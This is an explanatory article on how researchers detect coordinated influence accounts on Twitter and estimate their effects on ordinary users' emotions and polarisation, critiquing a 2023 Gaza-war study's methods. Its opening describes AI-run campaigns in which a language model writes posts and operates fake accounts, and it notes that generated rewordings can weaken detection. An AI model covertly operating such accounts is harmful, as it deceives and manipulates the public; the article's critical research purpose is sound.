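# Measuring what AI-run influence campaigns do to ordinary users' emotions and polarisation: what research on Twitter can and cannot show

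## Coordinated accounts, organic users and the effect to be measured

An influence campaign on social media uses many accounts with a shared goal to sway the public. Much of the research on such campaigns concerns Twitter, which became X in 2023, because for years the company let outsiders collect posts in bulk and published the accounts it had caught. Most of this research is about finding the accounts, while a smaller part examines whether ordinary users who encounter them pass the messages on, and whether they write, feel or think differently afterwards. In an AI-run campaign, a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, writes the posts, operates the accounts, or does both. People may still set the aims and pick the targets.

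Suppose a user retweets a post about a war, with no way of knowing that the account that wrote it belongs to a coordinated network, and her own posts over the next week are angrier than the week before. The contact may have caused the anger. But the war may also have taken a bad turn that week and angered everyone following it, or she may have retweeted the post because she was already getting angrier. Or the week before may have been unusually calm for her, so that almost any week would have looked angry by comparison. The data look the same in all four cases, with a retweet followed by angrier posts.

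Studies of retweets have not established how much coordinated accounts influence organic users. Tardelli, Nizzoli and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics of Coordinated Online Behavior*, called the existing results on influence "scant and contradictory". One earlier study found that coordinated users strongly influence other users in the same retweet chain, while another found that they mostly influence one another.

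### What counts as coordinated

Most of these researchers call accounts coordinated when their activity is so alike that an observer judges them to be acting together. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), for example, looked for "a surprising lack of independence" between accounts in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. Coordinated accounts need not be fake, and their owners need not have a plan.

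Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is coordination that involves deception. Facebook introduced the term in July 2018, while removing accounts of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts around the 2016 US election. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, traces how the term's meaning changed. At first it covered people or pages working together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing; a year later Facebook made fake accounts central to it. Meta, which owns Facebook, still ties the term to false identities in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), and the company's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy applies regardless of content or ideology. The term therefore covers a network of fake accounts even if its posts are true, but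 not a crowd of real people posting falsehoods. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok reserved tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then stayed away. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and misled no Facebook users.

Whether an account is harmful is also a separate question from whether it is inauthentic. Mannocci and colleagues point to participants in the Arab Spring who hid their identities from their governments, and to hate groups that organise openly.

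An influence operation is an organised, usually covert attempt to sway a public, often run or funded by a state. The term has no agreed description, which *Influence Operations in Social Networks* (2025) attributes to the number of disciplines that study the subject. Platforms also disagree in practice. When a Chinese propaganda effort known as Spamouflage attacked the Hong Kong pro-democracy movement, Google and Twitter removed its accounts as an influence or information operation. Reddit noticed the same low-quality, one-sided material but decided that it broke no rules.

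Activists and fan groups look coordinated because they do what an influence operation does. They push one hashtag at the same time, share the same petition and retweet the same leader, though fans often do this without planning it together. The ten largest coordinated communities that Tardelli and colleagues detected in tweets about the 2019 British general election included Labour supporters, Conservative supporters, Scottish nationalists and a group protesting against a pension-age law that hurt women born in the 1950s. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) takes its examples of legitimate coordination from members of the US Congress and from academic security researchers, who tend to tweet about the same conference in the same week.

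If party activists count as coordinated accounts, then a Labour voter who retweets a Labour activist has had contact with a coordinated account, and a study could treat her anger about the election that week as a possible effect of that contact.

An organic user ought to be a real person acting on her own behalf. In practice the term covers anyone the detection method did not flag, which can be nearly everybody. Loru, Cinelli and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity*, had 11 million tweets from about 1.2 million users before the same British election. They computed coordination scores for the most active 1% of retweeters, 10,782 accounts, and labelled those above the median score as coordinated. A cut at the median puts about half the scored accounts on each side however much coordination there is. The more than one million users who were never scored all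 counted as non-coordinated. Checking by hand, the researchers found twelve false positives out of 5,450 accounts, including the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn and BBC News, and relabelled them as non-coordinated. These twelve attracted so many retweets and replies that leaving them in would have inflated the apparent reach of coordination.

### How researchers know which accounts are coordinated

Sometimes the platform tells researchers which accounts belonged to an influence operation. On 17 October 2018 (the date given in the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran*, 2018), Twitter opened an archive of the influence operations it had found. It began with 3,841 accounts that the company linked to the IRA and 770 that it thought might come from Iran, with more than 10 million tweets between them. The archive had grown to more than 140 datasets from 21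 countries by the time *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used it.

A platform can see sign-up details and connection data that outsiders cannot, so its attributions deserve weight, but they are hard to check and some have been wrong. In a footnote to its announcement, Twitter acknowledged that it first identified 228 accounts as Russian and later tied them to Venezuela. In 2019 it added 418 accounts that behaved much like the IRA's but that it could not firmly attribute to the agency. The archive records what the accounts posted but not whose feeds the posts reached. The IRA wrote far more in Russian than in English, so a count of its tweets is a poor measure of what Americans saw.

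The archive holds only operations that Twitter caught. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 labelled operations and found that crude timing tests, which ignore people's daily rhythms, picked out the labelled accounts best. This is surprising, because accounts trying to blend in should be harder to separate from ordinary ones. The researchers suspect either that better-hidden operations never made it into the archive or that the way other researchers sampled the ordinary accounts exaggerates the contrast. If the archive does favour clumsy operations, effects measured with it may not apply to better-hidden ones.

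The alternative is to infer coordination from behaviour, by means of a similarity network. The researcher starts by choosing behavioural traces. Luceri and colleagues use five: retweeting the same tweets, sharing the same links, using the same hashtags in the same order, retweeting the same people within seconds, and posting nearly the same text (a trace that generated text, with its endless rewordings, may weaken). Take links as the example. Each account becomes a list of numbers, one for each link in the data. The number goes up with how often the account shared the link and down with how many other accounts shared it, so that two accounts with an obscure blog in common count as more alike than two that both posted a BBC headline. The score for a pair of accounts with lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

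similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity score is 0 when two accounts share no links in common and 1 when they share the same links in the same proportions. Connecting every pair that scores above 0 usually gives a very tangled graph, which then needs pruning. The older method deletes the weak connections and flags every account that still has a connection. Luceri and colleagues instead prune accounts by eigenvector centrality, a score that is high when an account resembles many others with high scores, and flag the accounts at the top. They reason that a close resemblance between two accounts may only mean that their owners are friends, whereas the accounts in an operation resemble one another as a group.

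They tested this on archived operations from six countries or pairs of countries, against ordinary users who had used the same hashtags in the same periods. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen operation account above a randomly chosen ordinary one, and random guessing scores 0.5. Deleting weak connections, with the settings of earlier studies, scored between 0.47 and 0.61 depending on the trace. Tuning the settings raised that to between 0.52 and 0.72, but tuning requires knowing which accounts belong to the operation, which nobody knows for a new campaign. Ranking accounts by centrality in a network that joined all five traces reached 0.84.

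Methods that identify coordinated accounts by their similar behaviour assume that genuine users act independently, but genuine users read the same news, which can make them look coordinated. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a claim that thirteen states had coordinated their operations with one another. It added ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time, ran 197 comparisons, and found no statistically significant evidence that the states had coordinated.

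Iannucci and colleagues make the more general point that whether two accounts acted together more than chance would allow depends on what the baseline attributes to chance. When the baseline ignores both daily rhythms and viral posts, 84% of the networks they built have enough signal for easy detection, compared with 36% when it allows for posts going viral. Their search also found a group denser than chance in almost every network, even where that group had little or nothing to do with the labelled operation, so a tight cluster on its own is weak evidence of an operation.

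Their best result, a median F1 of 0.62, came from accounts retweeting the same post. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that were flagged correctly with the share of accounts that should be flagged and were, and a perfect score is 1. Over all the single-trace networks, the best median was 0.40. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025) had compared twenty methods on the same operations in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, and the best of those scored almost the same, 0.39. Campaigns that are new to a method are harder still to detect. The classifier that Vargas and colleagues built scored 0.98 on new activity by known campaigns but 0.71 on unseen campaigns, mainly because it wrongly flagged more innocent communities.

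Errors of this size carry over into any estimate of effects. If the method wrongly flags genuine partisans, the estimate mixes the effect of a covert campaign with the effect of talking to one's own side. Operators' accounts that the method misses are counted as organic users, and because they often retweet their colleagues and change tone on instruction, they look like very suggestible members of the public. Some people classed as having had no contact will also have encountered unflagged accounts, which shrinks any difference between the groups.

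### Reaching, angering and dividing people are different outcomes

Exposure means that a coordinated post appeared in a user's feed. Public Twitter data do not record this, so researchers often use potential exposure instead, meaning that the user might have seen the post because, for example, they followed the account. Adoption, which is visible in these data, means that an organic user retweeted, quoted or replied to a coordinated account's post. It shows that the post reached someone, but a reply may be a rebuttal, and users choose whether to adopt a post.

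Expressed emotion is the emotion that a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, assigns to a post. It might score each post from 0 to 1 for anger. The emotion change score is a user's average after contact minus the average before. Felt emotion is what the author actually feels, and nobody can infer it from the text with confidence. People write furious posts while in a good mood, and frightened people sometimes post nothing. If a user's retweets count among her posts, retweeting angry material also raises her anger score, even if her own writing hasn't changed.

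An average can also hide changes in individual users' anger. Suppose half the users in a study become 0.1 angrier after contact and half become 0.1 calmer. The average change is zero, yet the users have moved apart. This pattern could be called anger divergence. A study of tweets about the 2023 Gaza war calls it polarisation, which is confusing because anger can diverge between people with identical politics and rise equally in political opponents.

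Political scientists usually use "polarisation" to mean one of three things. Ideological polarisation is the distance between people's political positions, for example on taxes or a ceasefire. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side, which surveys usually measure by asking people to rate that side from 0 to 100. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two sides to be. An operation that impersonated extremists on both sides could plausibly increase perceived polarisation without changing anyone's own position. An anger score measures none of these, so finding angrier posts does not show that the public has become more polarised.

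### Separating the effect of contact from everything else

Whatever the outcome, the quantity of interest is the difference between what contacted users did and what the same users would have done without contact. Nobody can observe what they would have done. The usual substitute is a comparison group of similar users who had no contact, and the usual calculation is the difference-in-differences:

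effect = (contacted after − contacted before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In an invented example, the average fear score among users who retweeted a coordinated account rises from 0.30 in the week before to 0.40 in the week after. Among similar users who did not, it rises from 0.29 to 0.38 over the same two weeks. The estimated effect of contact is the difference between the two rises, 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. Someone who looks only at the first group may conclude that the campaign frightened people, though the users without contact showed nine tenths of the same rise.

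Most of what the subtraction removes in this example is the effect of a shared event, such as a bombing or an election result, that moved both groups at once. Shared events are a constant problem because operations post most when there is news to exploit, so contact coincides with bad news. The subtraction works only if the event affects both groups equally. People who retweet posts about a war probably follow it more closely than people who do not, so the same bombing may frighten them more, and the calculation would then attribute the extra fear to the campaign. Comparison users also have no date of contact, so the researcher has to assign them one, ideally the date of the contacted user each most resembles.

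Selection means that contact with coordinated accounts is not random. Users choose whom to follow and what to retweet, and the platform's ranking algorithm shows them more of what they already like. If contacted users are consistently angrier by the same amount, subtracting each group's starting level removes that difference. But difference-in-differences also assumes that without contact both groups would have changed by the same amount. Someone being drawn into a cause violates this assumption if she grows angrier each month and eventually retweets a coordinated account, but her posts would have grown angrier anyway. Researchers can make the assumption more or less credible by looking at several earlier weeks, but they cannot prove it.

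Regression to the mean can make contact with a campaign seem to calm users. Any short stretch of a person's posts is partly luck, so after an unusually extreme stretch the next one tends to be closer to her normal level. A user is more likely to retweet an angry post on an angry day. Her posts before contact will therefore be angrier than usual, and her later posts will drift back down even if the contact had no effect. The drift also mimics anger divergence. If researchers sort any set of users by one week's anger and measure them again a week later, the calmest will on average have become angrier and the angriest calmer, even without a campaign.

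A user's change score can vary considerably by chance. Suppose the scores of her individual posts vary around a steady average with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.3. If her change score compares the average of five posts before contact with the average of five after, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.19. With fifty posts on each side, this falls to 0.06. Averaging over a thousand users cancels most of this chance variation in the mean change, but the individual changes remain just as spread out. A wide spread therefore means little unless it is compared with the spread among comparison users who posted about as often.

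Choosing a comparison group with the same starting scores can make the problem worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that contacted users normally score 0.50 for anger and everyone else 0.30. A researcher who matches them on a single week in which both scored 0.40 has picked contacted users in a calm week and other users in an angry one. If those differences from normal were due to chance, both groups then return to their usual scores. The contacted users rise by 0.10, the others fall by 0.10, and the formula gives an effect of 0.20 where there is none. Matching on a long history of posts makes this error much less likely. A placebo test can help detect it by running the same analysis where no effect is possible, for instance with a pretend date of contact set weeks before the real one. If an effect still appears, the study design is producing it.

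## The 2023 Gaza study: adoption and emotional change

Dey, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Coordinated Activity Modulates the Behavior and Emotions of Organic Users*, measured adoption and expressed emotion in the same set of tweets from the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They concluded that coordinated accounts had spread their messages through at least a tenth of the network, and that users who interacted with these accounts later wrote more fearful, sadder and more pessimistic posts. The paper came out in February 2024 and was later published with the same abstract in the companion proceedings of that year's ACM Web Conference.

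The data cover 62 days, from 1 September to 1 November 2023. The researchers collected tweets with English, Arabic and Hebrew keywords such as "Gaza", "West Bank" and "missiles", and used terms such as "FIFA" to filter out irrelevant ones. This left 3,584,175 tweets from more than 1.3 million users. They analysed the English tweets, about 93% of the total: 2,935,621 retweets, 206,663 replies, 40,001 quotes and 150,997 original tweets. The emotion results use only the original tweets, about one for every nine users.

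### Finding the coordinated accounts

The researchers ranked accounts by their centrality in a network that combines five behavioural traces, following the method of Luceri and colleagues. They labelled the top 5% (1,034 accounts) as coordinated.

This rule flags the same share of accounts however much coordination there is, as a cut at the median would. Luceri and colleagues had instead recommended a fixed cut-off at a centrality score of 0.01. In their tests, more than 99% of the accounts above that score belonged to an operation. Dey and colleagues give no error rate for their cut-off.

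The researchers checked 100 of the 1,034 accounts by hand. Sixty-two were gone, either deleted by their owners or suspended by Twitter, and nine had protected their tweets. Sixty-eight had fewer than 2,000 followers, and 32 had posted more than 100,000 times. The researchers did not check 100 ordinary accounts from the same data, so the 62 missing accounts are hard to interpret. They would be good evidence that the method had found something unusual if 10 of the ordinary accounts had also disappeared, but weak evidence if 50 had.

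All three researchers later worked on *Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a stricter search covering the same war. It started with about 4.6 million tweets from September to mid-December 2023. It kept only the top 0.001% of connections between accounts, ranked by similarity, and ignored groups with fewer than six members, which left 541 accounts in 11 groups. The largest group mostly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. But another group pasted a ceasefire appeal from a Quaker lobbying organisation, a third retweeted the press office of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community, and a fourth asked for satellite internet for Gaza.

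Elmas and colleagues also looked for misleading claims in the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had retweeted. They found 12, all in three of the groups. There may have been more, because a language model screened the posts and a researcher checked only the ones it flagged. Dey and colleagues describe coordinated users as malicious, but if their 1,034 accounts were as mixed as these 11 groups, many of the contacts they studied were with people campaigning openly.

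### A tenth of the activity

The four adoption measures come from *Red Bots Do It Better* (Luceri, Deb and colleagues, 2019), which used them to study bots (automated accounts) around the 2018 US midterm elections. Dey and colleagues replaced bots with coordinated accounts and humans with organic users.

| Measure | Formula | Gaza, 2023 | Liberal bots, 2018 | Conservative bots, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
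| Retweet pervasiveness | organic retweets of coordinated accounts ÷ all organic retweets | 10.51% | 14.1% | 25.6% |
| Reply rate | organic replies to coordinated accounts ÷ all organic replies | 10.62% | 4.5% | 15.5% |
| Organic-to-coordinated rate | organic interactions with coordinated accounts ÷ all organic activity | 9.87% | 12.3% | 23.2% |
| Tweet success rate | coordinated tweets that organic users retweeted ÷ all coordinated tweets | 36.58% | 35.3% | 35.0% |

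The 2018 figures compare bots with humans on the same political side. The success rates also have different thresholds, since one human retweet was enough in 2018 but the Gaza formula requires more than one.

The retweet and reply percentages have different denominators, so they don't support Dey and colleagues' inference that organic users replied to coordinated accounts slightly more often than they retweeted them. If the denominators are all the English retweets and all the English replies, then 10.51% is about 309,000 retweets and 10.62% is about 22,000 replies, or about 14 retweets for every reply.

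The claim about a tenth of the network is harder to defend. The researchers counted 1,766 organic users who retweeted or replied to a coordinated account, or 0.13% of organic users, and 1,326,695 who did not. The figures near 10% in the table are shares of activity, and a small number of very active users can produce a large share of it.

How active the 1,766 users would have to be depends on the denominator, for which the paper gives no counts. If it is every English retweet in the data, these users made about 309,000 retweets of coordinated accounts, or about 175 each, while the average user in the dataset made about two retweets in total. Some people do retweet that much, but accounts that retweet a coordinated network this often in two months may well also be members of it that the detection missed.

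The denominator could instead be only the retweets made by the 1,766 users themselves. If they made 20 each (an invented figure), the total would be 35,320, and 10.51% of that is about 3,700, or two per person. The result would then apply only to people who had interacted with a coordinated account at least once, and not to the other 1.3 million. Among that smaller group, about a tenth of retweets would be of posts by coordinated accounts.

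The published percentages are not enough to tell which denominator the researchers used. Applying the retweet and reply rates to all the English retweets and replies gives about 330,000 interactions, or 9.9% of all the English tweets. This is very close to the reported 9.87%, so it fits the larger denominator. However, with those rates, the result depends only on how people divide their activity between retweets, replies and original posts. If the 1,766 users divided theirs roughly as everyone else did, the smaller denominator would fit just as well.

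The 0.13% figure counts only adoption, and some of the other 1.3 million users may have read coordinated posts and scrolled on. It can also miss the influence of accounts that promote other people's posts. In eight of the 11 groups that Elmas and colleagues found, at least 95% of the activity was retweets. If such a group pushes a preacher's post into more feeds and organic users then retweet it, the four measures don't count those retweets unless the method also flagged the preacher.

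Elmas and colleagues concluded that the accounts these groups amplified generally got little engagement from anyone else, and that the campaigns did not spread far into organic networks. That conclusion is closer to the 0.13% figure than to the figure of a tenth. But some of their own figures fit it poorly. An Indonesian news account that one group promoted got only 6% of its retweets from that group, and an Indian fact-checking organisation got 29% from the group promoting it, so most of their retweets came from elsewhere.

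The success rate of 36.58% means that nearly two thirds of the coordinated tweets received no more than one organic retweet. The paper does not report the same rate for ordinary users' tweets about the war, so it is unclear whether 36.58% is high.

### Interactions after repeated contact

Dey and colleagues next examined what organic users did after their first, second and third interactions with coordinated accounts. The share of their interactions that involved coordinated accounts rose with each successive interaction, passing 40% in the week after the third. The researchers suggest that the coordinated accounts' content may have attracted these users.

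Part of the rise may come from how the study calculated the shares. For the first and second steps, it used a user's activity between one contact and the next, which can include only the contacts at either end. For the third step, it used all activity up to the end of the data, which can include any number of contacts, so this share has room to grow that the earlier ones lack.

Selection can also produce a rise. Imagine 1,000 users who each interact with ten posts. For 900 of them, each interaction has a 5% chance of being with a coordinated account; for the other 100, the chance is 50%. These chances stay the same throughout. About 461 users will have at least one contact, and their average chance is 15%. Only about 105 will have three or more, nearly all of them from the 50% group, and their average chance is 46%. A researcher who compares these averages would see coordinated accounts'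 share of interactions triple after repeated contact, but only because most of the 5% group is no longer counted.

To separate attraction from selection, the researchers could have followed only the users who eventually reached three contacts and compared each user's later behaviour with their earlier behaviour. Even then, a user might have been growing more interested in the war and retweeting more posts from everyone who wrote about it.

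### Emotion before and after contact

A classifier gave each tweet a probability between 0 and 1 for each of 11 emotions: anticipation, joy, love, optimism, surprise, trust, anger, disgust or contempt, fear, pessimism and sadness. The emotion analysis counted only original tweets, so retweeting someone else's angry post could not raise a user's score.

In the 2023 Gaza study, coordinated accounts expressed less love and optimism than organic users, and more anger and disgust. By contrast, Loru and colleagues found that before the 2019 British election, coordinated users typically posted less harmful content than others.

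They then calculated emotion change scores for each contact, using organic users' tweets from within one day, three days or one week before and after it. They averaged the changes over all tweets and users and assessed them with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than those in another.

After the third contact, most negative emotions rose, and the paper's conclusion highlights pessimism, sadness and fear. Positive emotions fell, but many of these decreases were not statistically significant. Some patterns were similar after the first and second contacts, and longer time windows showed more significant differences. Trust fell for up to three days after the second contact but did not change significantly over a week. Anger was lower in the three days after the third contact but higher over the full week.

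The researchers found the result for anger odd and plotted each user's three-day change scores. They report that users "diverge into three distinct groups" as contacts accumulate, with one group growing angrier and another more subdued. They call this divergence polarisation, but name no statistical test for the number of groups.

### Other explanations for the emotional change

The war began on 7 October, the 37th day of the study's 62-day window. Most of the tweets probably date from after that, since less than 0.5% of the larger dataset that Elmas and colleagues used came from the month before. For a user who first retweeted a coordinated account on 8 October, the week before was almost entirely before the war and the week after was during it. For someone whose third contact came on 16 October, the following week included the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, which killed many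 civilians. These users would very likely have written sadder and more fearful posts whatever they had retweeted.

The keywords make this worse because the dataset contains only tweets that matched terms about the conflict. A change score compares what a user wrote about the war with what she had written earlier about Gaza or Jerusalem, and leaves out everything she posted about other subjects. A rise in fear therefore shows that her tweets about the conflict became more fearful, which one would expect as the conflict became more frightening.

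The researchers did not run a difference-in-differences on the emotion scores against users who had not interacted with a coordinated account. They could have drawn a comparison group from the more than 1.3 million such users, choosing people who had written about the war on the same dates. In *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) used tweets about the Extinction Rebellion climate protests to compare users who had interacted with bots with matched users who had not.

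The comparison users would also need to be about as active on Twitter, because people with three contacts are probably unusually heavy users, and heavy use goes with worse feelings anyway. In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, people reported 0.19 SD more outrage when they were using Twitter than when they were not. An organic user who spends the first weeks of a war on the site might retweet more coordinated accounts and also become more outraged, without either causing the other.

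Eleven emotions, three windows and three contacts make 99 possible tests. If nothing had changed, about one of them would be significant at the 0.01 level by chance, so chance alone is a poor explanation for many significant results. I think the more serious problem is that the tests count results as separate evidence when they may not be independent.

If the researchers ran the statistical tests on individual tweets, as their description suggests, then one person's ten posts about the same bombing count as ten independent observations. Elmas and colleagues used a stricter method, averaging each user's tweets before testing and lowering the significance threshold to account for the number of tests. Two of the groups they studied had fear scores that were significant at the 0.001 level before that correction but not after it.

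The three anger groups may result from averaging too few posts per user. Suppose the classifier gives nearly every post an anger score of about 0.1 or about 0.9, and each user's posts get one or the other at random with equal probability. A user with one post before contact and one after will then have a change score of about −0.8 a quarter of the time, 0 half of the time and +0.8 a quarter of the time. A plot of many such users' change scores will have three peaks, even though no user's anger has changed. Dey and colleagues do not say how many posts each user contributed, or how many of the 1,766 users reached a third contact.

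The researchers' hand-picked examples provide little evidence of emotional change. One user attacked a politician's "selective faux outrage" after the first contact and posted about Angelina Jolie's plea for peace after the third. The researchers present this as a fall in anger, but the later post reads like a news headline, so it may show only what the user chose to share.

The researchers sometimes describe a causal effect and sometimes only an association. Their title describes coordinated activity as "modulating" emotions, while their abstract says only that the rise in engagement "is paralleled by" an emotional shift. In the conclusion, they write that the interactions "can have" psychological effects and call for more research. The data support the weaker claim of an association. A very small group of users interacted with accounts that behaved alike, and the group's original tweets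 about the conflict became more negative as the war began and escalated. We don't know how much of that change, if any, the accounts caused.

### Emotion scores and what people feel

Even with a good comparison group, a higher fear score might not mean that anyone was more afraid. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Depending on the emotion, their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The language models generally did better than the human readers, who did better when they shared the writer's age group, gender and race.

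The writers in that study labelled the emotions they believed their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt at the time. So outsiders often misread even what a post was meant to convey. Many of the posts also included images, and the list had 28 categories, which makes agreement harder than a short list would.

Text seems to be a more reliable guide to whether people feel good or bad than to how worked up they are. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a companion agent that inferred emotions from people's accounts of their daily lives. Its estimates of how pleasant they felt correlated with their own ratings at 0.67, but its estimates of arousal (how excited or calm they felt) correlated at only 0.24. Estimates from a simple word list correlated at 0.32 for pleasantness and 0.02 for arousal.

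El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, found the same difference when they compared speakers' own reports with the predictions of models trained on observers' labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored about 0.3 for pleasantness and about 0 for arousal. The pleasantness score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the subject mattered personally to the speaker. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant and differ mainly in arousal, so a classifier may detect that a user feels bad but not reliably tell whether she is angry or sad.

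Over longer periods, people's posts do reflect their state of mind to some extent. Settanni and Marengo (2015), in *Sharing feelings online*, gave questionnaires to 201 adult Facebook users in northern Italy and found that those with more depression and anxiety expressed negative emotions more often in their posts. But Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2022), in *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, report that earlier studies comparing individuals' posts with emotion questionnaires found only low to moderate correlations.

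Pellert and colleagues got much better results for whole communities. Over 20 days in November 2020, they collected 268,128 mood reports from readers of an Austrian newspaper's website and compared the daily share of good moods with the average sentiment of posts in its forum. The correlation was 0.93. With tweets by Austrian users it was 0.63, or 0.90 if they allowed for a one-day lag in the tweets' sentiment. Negative emotion was harder to measure than positive emotion. On the newspaper forum, the use of words from a standard negative list had almost no correlation with mood.

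Averaging over thousands of people cancels out individual misreadings and leaves the mood they share, much of which comes from the news. Daily averages are therefore useful for following a country's mood through a pandemic. In the Gaza study, the shared mood is a problem because the researchers needed to remove the common reaction to the war to see an effect of contact.

Someone's writing can also change without a measurable change in mood. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of mindfulness training, participants who used a specialised AI platform showed a larger positive shift in the sentiment of their text than those who used a general chatbot, but the two groups' own mood ratings did not differ significantly. Participants rated their mood by choosing an emoji, a coarse measure that could have missed a real difference. Still, a researcher with only the text would have concluded that one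 group felt better.

Classifiers can also confuse the subject of a post with the writer's emotion. Elmas and colleagues, using a different classifier from the Gaza study's, found that the median fear score among ordinary, non-coordinated users was 0.613 out of 1, compared with 0.173 for anger. The highest median fear score, 0.933, belonged to a group that mostly retweeted Islamic greetings from a Pakistani religious organisation. The researchers attribute this to the urgent tone of the organisation's appeals for solidarity, but also warn that the classifier handles Arabic and Urdu unevenly. The classifier may score almost any post about Gaza as fearful.

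Toxicity scores do not reliably identify deceptive campaigns. The group promoting the Indian fact-checking organisation spread five of the 12 misleading posts, yet its members' tweets were less toxic than ordinary users' tweets. Across the 11 groups, Elmas and colleagues found no significant correlation between the number of misleading posts and either toxicity or fear, but 11 groups are too few to rule out a moderate one.

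Hate is easy to overcount, as Ferrara (2026) showed in *Manufactured Divisiveness*, using 25.08 million tweets by 8,275 accounts from seven operations in Twitter's archive. Ferrara, who also worked on the Gaza study, used a language model to flag posts that were hostile or divisive towards a group of outsiders. The model agreed well with a human on a sample of 100 posts, with a kappa of 0.82. Researchers often report the output of such a detector as a rate of hate or toxicity.

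Ferrara then sorted the 5,457 flagged items by their target. About 50.1% attacked people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality or a similar identity. Another 30.4% attacked parties, politicians or ideologies, and 19.5% attacked states and their foreign policies. Calling all of it hate speech would therefore overstate the amount of hate by a factor of about two, or between 1.5 and 2.2 depending on how broadly identity is defined. Only 18.7% of the flagged items both attacked an identity and either dehumanised people or called for their exclusion or harm.

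The mix of flagged items varied greatly between operations. In one Russian operation, 68% were identity attacks, while in one Venezuelan operation, 94.2% were partisan and only 3.9% attacked an identity. If a study exposed people to both operations and recorded only a "hate" score, it would not distinguish identity attacks from partisan messages.

These proportions depend on a sorting rule that agreed only moderately with an expert (kappa = 0.52). Three experts also disagreed with each other about whether such posts were hostile or divisive. Their pairwise agreement was between 0.37 and 0.50 on 102 posts chosen to include many borderline cases. The best of 19 language models reached 0.60 agreement with the experts' majority view, and larger or newer models were not consistently better.

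Ferrara also compared the language model's emotion labels with independent lists of emotional words, using 5,332 of the posts. On a scale from 0 (the word lists could not separate labelled posts from the rest) to 1 (they separated them completely), fear scored 0.105 and anger 0.060. A second set of word lists gave 0.134 for fear and 0.096 for anger. For disgust, the relationship was slightly negative. Word lists miss sarcasm and context, so the weak agreement does not show whether the errors came from the lists or the language model.

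## Other studies of reach and of users' later posts

The adoption measures in the Gaza study miss posts that coordinated accounts promoted but did not write. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) examines how such posts spread, using the same tweets about the 2019 British election as Loru and colleagues. The researchers took 49,331 tweets that non-coordinated users had written and at least one coordinated account had retweeted. For each tweet, they reconstructed a cascade, a tree showing who picked up the tweet from whom.

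### Coordinated accounts in retweet cascades

Reconstructing the cascades involves guesswork, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original author, even if the user saw the tweet only because a friend had retweeted it. The researchers assumed that each user had retweeted it from the account she followed that had shared it most recently. Someone who retweets the author directly is at level 1 of the cascade, someone who retweets it from her is at level 2, and so on.

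Coordinated accounts had an average level of 1.26, compared with 1.56 for other accounts, and retweeted after an average of 259 minutes rather than 354. On average, slightly more people retweeted the tweet directly from each coordinated account (0.61, compared with 0.53 for other accounts).

The last of these differences could easily be chance. The researchers calculated the averages from 50,000 bootstrap samples, redrawing their data at random each time to see how much each average would vary. Across these samples, the average of 0.61 had a standard deviation of 0.12, which is larger than the gap of 0.08. The researchers call the gap significant, but they appear to have run the significance test on the bootstrap samples themselves, and with 50,000 of them almost any difference would come out as significant.

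The differences in level and speed are too large to be chance, but heavy use of Twitter might explain them. Someone who is on Twitter all day will tend to retweet sooner, which puts them closer to the tweet's author because fewer people have shared it before them. The coordinated accounts all came from the top 1% of retweeters. The researchers say the comparison accounts were just as active, but they count 205,277 retweeters in the cascades, about 17% of all users in the dataset, so most of these people must have been less active.

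Coordinated accounts made up a larger share of small cascades than of large ones. The researchers suggest that these accounts help a tweet start to spread, while ordinary users drive the later spread. Part of the pattern comes from how the researchers chose the tweets. Every cascade had at least one coordinated retweeter, so any tweet with only one retweet must have got it from a coordinated account. The study also did not compare these tweets with similar ones that coordinated accounts had not retweeted, so it cannot show whether their retweets made a tweet travel further.

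Cinelli and colleagues also calculated what share of the ordinary accounts in a cascade had picked up the tweet from a coordinated account, directly or through other accounts. The share varied widely. It was 82% in one cascade of 911 accounts, 108 of them coordinated, and zero in another where 16 of the 20 accounts were coordinated. Even the 82% figure does not measure the coordinated accounts' effect, since some of those people would have come across the tweet anyway.

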